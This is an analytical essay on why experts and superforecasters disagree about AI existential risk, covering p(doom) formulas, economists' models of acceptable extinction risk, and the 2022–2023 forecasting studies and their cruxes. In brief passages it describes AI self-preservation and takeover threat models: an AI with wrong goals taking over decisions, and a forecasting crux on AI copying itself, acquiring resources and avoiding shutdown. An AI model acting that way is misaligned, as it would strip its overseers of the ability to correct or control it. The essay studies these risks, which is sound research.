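**p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄**

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ is the chance that, if they start out right, it can't adjust them when circumstances change. Someone who gives every step a 15% chance gets a total of 0.6%. Doubling each chance to 30% raises the total to 4.6%, more than seven times as much. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median probability of AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and a gap of that size can arise without a dramatic disagreement about any one premise.

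The formula also treats human extinction or permanent disempowerment as certain once an AI with the wrong goals is in charge, which raises the total. It leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which lowers it.

### How much risk economists would accept

Some economists take the probability of extinction as given and ask what people should do about it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. It makes sense to keep using the AI as long as:

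**extinction risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year**

At first the left side is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%. But as people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses value to them, which economists call risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, they use the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies is one in three. At 2, they stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12%, and they should never use the AI.

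Jones also considers a single gamble, taken once when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | For 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the second row. On the model's scale of well-being, the average American's life today scores 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway. Longer lives are much more valuable because they add years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. If people also give much more weight to the future, Jones finds that halving the death rate can justify an extinction risk of over 90%.

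That last result is a good reason to examine the assumptions in Jones's model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse. Counting it as worse would make the acceptable risks smaller.

Growiec and Prettner use a similar method but get more extreme answers. If AI brings 30% growth and people discount the future by 1% a year, their planner would accept a 69% chance of immediate extinction with a risk aversion of 1, but only about 1 chance in 140,000 with a risk aversion of 2. Jones's comparable figure is 7.1%, for infinite consumption. Most of the difference from Jones comes from how much room for improvement each model leaves. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which puts them within 0.002%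 of the highest well-being the model allows, so AI can offer them too little to justify more than a tiny risk.

The economists agree more about spending to reduce the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. By that measure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

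Jones's main case assumes a 1% extinction risk over about a decade and that spending on safety could eliminate half of that risk. The best policy would then be to spend 15.8% of output on safety each year. With a risk of 0.5%, the figure is still 8.3%. Even without counting future generations, spending at least 1% makes sense in most of the cases he tried. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that doesn't reduce it much. The right budget therefore depends heavily on how well safety spending works, which Jones had to guess. But an economist can't conclude that extinction risk deserves little money just because extinction is very unlikely.

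### Tools, agents and explicit models

Growiec and Prettner cite Field's finding that AI experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and gives low odds of doom, while the other sees it as an agent that people can't control and gives high odds. Most growth models assume that AI is a tool, which puts economists in the first camp. Coey similarly complains that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the weak-links model and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. These criticisms don't apply to Growiec and Prettner's own model, in which AI makes the decisions and may pursue goals of its own.

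Many economists want to see the danger in an explicit model before they take it seriously. Coey quotes the profession's saying that "it takes a model to beat a model" and concedes that suggesting improvements is much easier than building them. The demand is reasonable, since a vague argument can hide a contradiction. Equations also let critics change one assumption and see what happens, as Boyd did with Forrester's model in 1972.

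But a model can be explicit without showing how likely a catastrophe is. World3 was explicit too, and economists rejected it because they didn't believe its assumptions. Growiec and Prettner's equations show how extinction could follow from a badly chosen goal, but they don't produce the four probabilities. Jones's models also start from an existing estimate of the risk. A more useful model would tie the chance of losing control to things researchers can measure, such as how often developers catch a system pursuing the wrong goal and whether their corrections still work in more capable successors.

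## Whether argument and outcomes have moved the AI forecasts

The 2022 tournament gave participants good reason to listen to each other, but over four months neither side changed the other's views much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that people instead look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon show them to be wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

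Neither pattern is conclusive. Someone who thinks the danger will begin only when AI surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. People who spend their time with others who share their worries may honestly misjudge what everyone else thinks. Both patterns concern only the worried participants, so they don't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts. People with very different priors can also reason correctly and still disagree.

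Some participants complained that the two sides had barely engaged with each other. One wrote that his team's discussions dwindled as the tournament went on. Another had spent so long on a forum where people worry about AI that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent advances were hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

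Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. In the tournament, all had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

Participants earned an hourly wage. The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

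| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement owed little to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them explained that OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than the three had expected. So some of the concerned group responded within weeks to evidence from the news rather than from the skeptics.

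The researchers' choice of participants also made a stalemate more likely. The skeptics had already been through the tournament and put the risk below 1% after months of argument.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

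They scored each crux in two ways. The value of information is how much a person should expect the answer to change their own estimate. A crux scores well on this measure if the event is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. The value of discrimination is how much closer the answer should bring two people's estimates, on average.

One of the best cruxes on the second measure concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned, were the median pair on this crux. (Both names are aliases.)

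| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two chances of a positive finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap afterward is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used for scoring, the reduction is 5.35%.

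Much of this apparent stubbornness is arithmetic. Yael's two conditional estimates, weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability, average out to the original estimate of 22.9%. The same must hold for anyone consistent, because someone who expects future evidence to lower their estimate should lower it now. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a positive finding is less likely than Yael does. Skeptics also have little room to expect a large change, since someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%.

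A surprise can therefore change forecasts even when the score is low. If evaluators found all three abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The gap would still be 24 percentage points, but the concerned participant's odds would be 33 times the skeptic's instead of 333 times.

### Four hypotheses about the disagreement

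Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two groups had failed to understand each other. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned group knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be hard and that they distrusted theories without real examples. The skeptics knew that the concerned group thought many different goals would give an AI a reason to seek power.

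The researchers took this as evidence against a misunderstanding. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but those differences explained little of their disagreement. For a typical participant, even the most informative crux was only 5% to 10% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Six cruxes, including whether American economic growth would average 4% or more, were uninformative for the median person in either group.

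A longer-range question about growth was more informative but harder to interpret. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the skeptics. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Each group was divided on this, which is another reason not to infer economists' views on extinction from their growth forecasts.

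Expectations about the more distant future explained more. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The medians were 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, but disagreed about when it would happen:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
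|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are separate medians, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

The agreement in the last row is weaker than it looks, because a very bad outcome could mean extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%.

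The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Skeptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. Their reasoning resembles the economists' argument about weak links, although most of the skeptics were selected for their forecasting records, not their knowledge of growth theory.

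The fourth hypothesis was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

The skeptics and the worried group also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needed explaining. Suppose an outcome requires four things to happen, each with a 60% chance given the ones before. The chance of all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. A skeptic who lists four things that must go wrong would put extinction at 13%, while a worried person who lists four things that must go right would put survival at 13% and extinction at 87%. The skeptics' summary left out the argument that survival requires several things to go right.

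Skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight. In the 1970s, Meadows thought a similar difference in standards of proof divided system modelers from econometricians. Another reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group had to rely on such arguments, because people who expect a break with the past need a theory of why it will happen, while skeptics can point to the past itself.

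That explains why the concerned group makes long arguments, but it doesn't make them more reliable. A useful test would check whether the same people trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, a general difference in standards of proof doesn't explain the disagreement. The researchers proposed studying this but had not done so.

The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run both studies, added that skeptics see the world as more resilient, according to an interview summary in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The groups also differed over how well people could coordinate to regulate AI.

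### The forecasts that came due by 2025

By mid-2025, researchers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI's results on mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions from many academic subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better than most participants had expected, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports:

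| Test | Probability superforecasters gave to the actual result | Probability experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But the rapid improvement of language models probably explains most of each result, so the true combined ratio must be much smaller. The experts, too, had thought these results unlikely.

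The experts' greater optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts may have expected technology in general to move faster, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

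Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending current trends. The skeptics' expectation of slow change is therefore a good default for many questions, though it led them to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk, so trusting the most accurate forecasters so far would not settle the dispute. But 38 questions, many of them not about AI, are only a rough measure of how well someone understands AI, and a weak correlation could have gone undetected.

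### Cruxes and timelines up to December 2026

The 2023 participants' answers show how they expected to react to events that have since happened or come closer:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it, skeptics / concerned | Skeptics' risk, if yes / if no | Concerned group's risk, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |
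| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% / 33% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 26% / 21% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |

The mathematics crux covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and an AI proof of it in November 2026 appears to settle the crux. In 2025, about a year before the proof, the median expert on the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

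Both groups in the 2023 study had thought such a result unlikely, though the skeptics had given it a higher chance than the other group. By their own account, it should hardly change anyone's estimate of existential risk. Even a very surprising event is weak evidence about that risk if it is about equally likely whether the risk is high or low.

AI forecasting has also improved quickly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. This doesn't settle the crux, because it compares AI in 2030 with the median forecast of ten superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than its members' individual forecasts. If AI beats that median, the median skeptic's risk estimate would double, but only to 0.2%.

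The crux depends on whether METR or a similar group reports by the end of 2030 that AI has the three dangerous abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panelists in May and June 2026 cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI had already reached a dangerous threshold. The crux is more specific, since a model can be dangerous without being able to copy itself or avoid shutdown.

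Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers in the last crux, now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That makes it less likely that three of the five will halve their estimates by 2030. If they don't, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would rise to 32% and the median skeptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues expected this crux to widen the disagreement by about 10% for the median pair.

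However, people don't always react as they say they will. Concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates when governments began paying attention to AI. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. One question asked them to suppose that AI had caused two increasingly severe disasters by 2030. Their median estimate of the risk in that case was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

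There is better evidence about timelines, because the panel has asked the same people twice. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages:

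| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as experts did, roughly halving the gap between the two groups in nine months. Superforecasters now expect some developments sooner than experts do. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. In the same survey, both groups thought the longest task AI could complete that reliably by the end of 2026 would take a person about three and a half hours. METR measured just over three hours for Mythos before the survey closed.

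The panel's dates for AGI are harder to interpret. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people have long placed AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future, so an earlier date may reflect that habit rather than new evidence. The panel's medians are 24 and 21 years away, both within that range.

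*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the result partly vindicates him, though he reports that his own forecasts were also too slow.

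Faster AI progress does not necessarily lead to high estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the panel experts' overall estimates of AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It also quotes Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%.

### What could be keeping the groups apart

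Disciplinary training explains less of the gap in AI forecasts than the comparison with the 1970s suggests. Superforecasters come from many fields but share a method. They typically start from how often similar things have happened and adjust as news arrives. In one large set of questions used to test them, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most things change little in that time, so forecasters who expect continuity tend to score well.

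A method, like a discipline, can therefore supply a starting probability and a standard of proof, but it doesn't determine the answer. Several members of the concerned group also had strong public forecasting records, and two of the skeptics were domain experts.

Selection must explain part of the gap. In 2023 the researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of that gap is not evidence about the professions they came from. Neither study followed people from before they entered the field, so neither can separate the effects of selection from those of training.

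Social groups also matter, though perhaps not through simple conformity. For each group, the most informative crux due to resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If most of the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median skeptic would not change their own estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among their peers as a sign of good new evidence. That is reasonable, but evidence that persuades one group may therefore never count for much with the other.

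It is hard to say which side has the stronger incentive to be biased. One commenter on the 2023 study argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake, because if they are right, they may be some of the most important people in history. Superforecasters could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% without losing much. On the other hand, nobody will ever embarrass a forecaster for giving extinction too low a chance. The skeptics spent more than twice as many hours on the project as the other side, which doesn't suggest they were avoiding challenges to their views.

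The lack of early feedback is the explanation that best fits the pattern of updates. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reversed himself after AI systems began placing near the top of forecasting competitions. He had begun working with an AI forecasting company by then, but the competition results were public. Superforecasters as a group have also raised their forecasts of AI's importance as results came in. There is no comparable result for extinction, and eight weeks of argument about it moved the median skeptic's forecast by 0.02 percentage points.

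A lack of feedback can't explain why the groups started so far apart. Explaining that still requires different priors, selection or both. The lack of feedback does suggest a test, though. If superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk partly because they expected slow progress, those who now expect faster progress should have become more worried. The superforecasters' unpublished median from the 2026 panel would help show whether they have.
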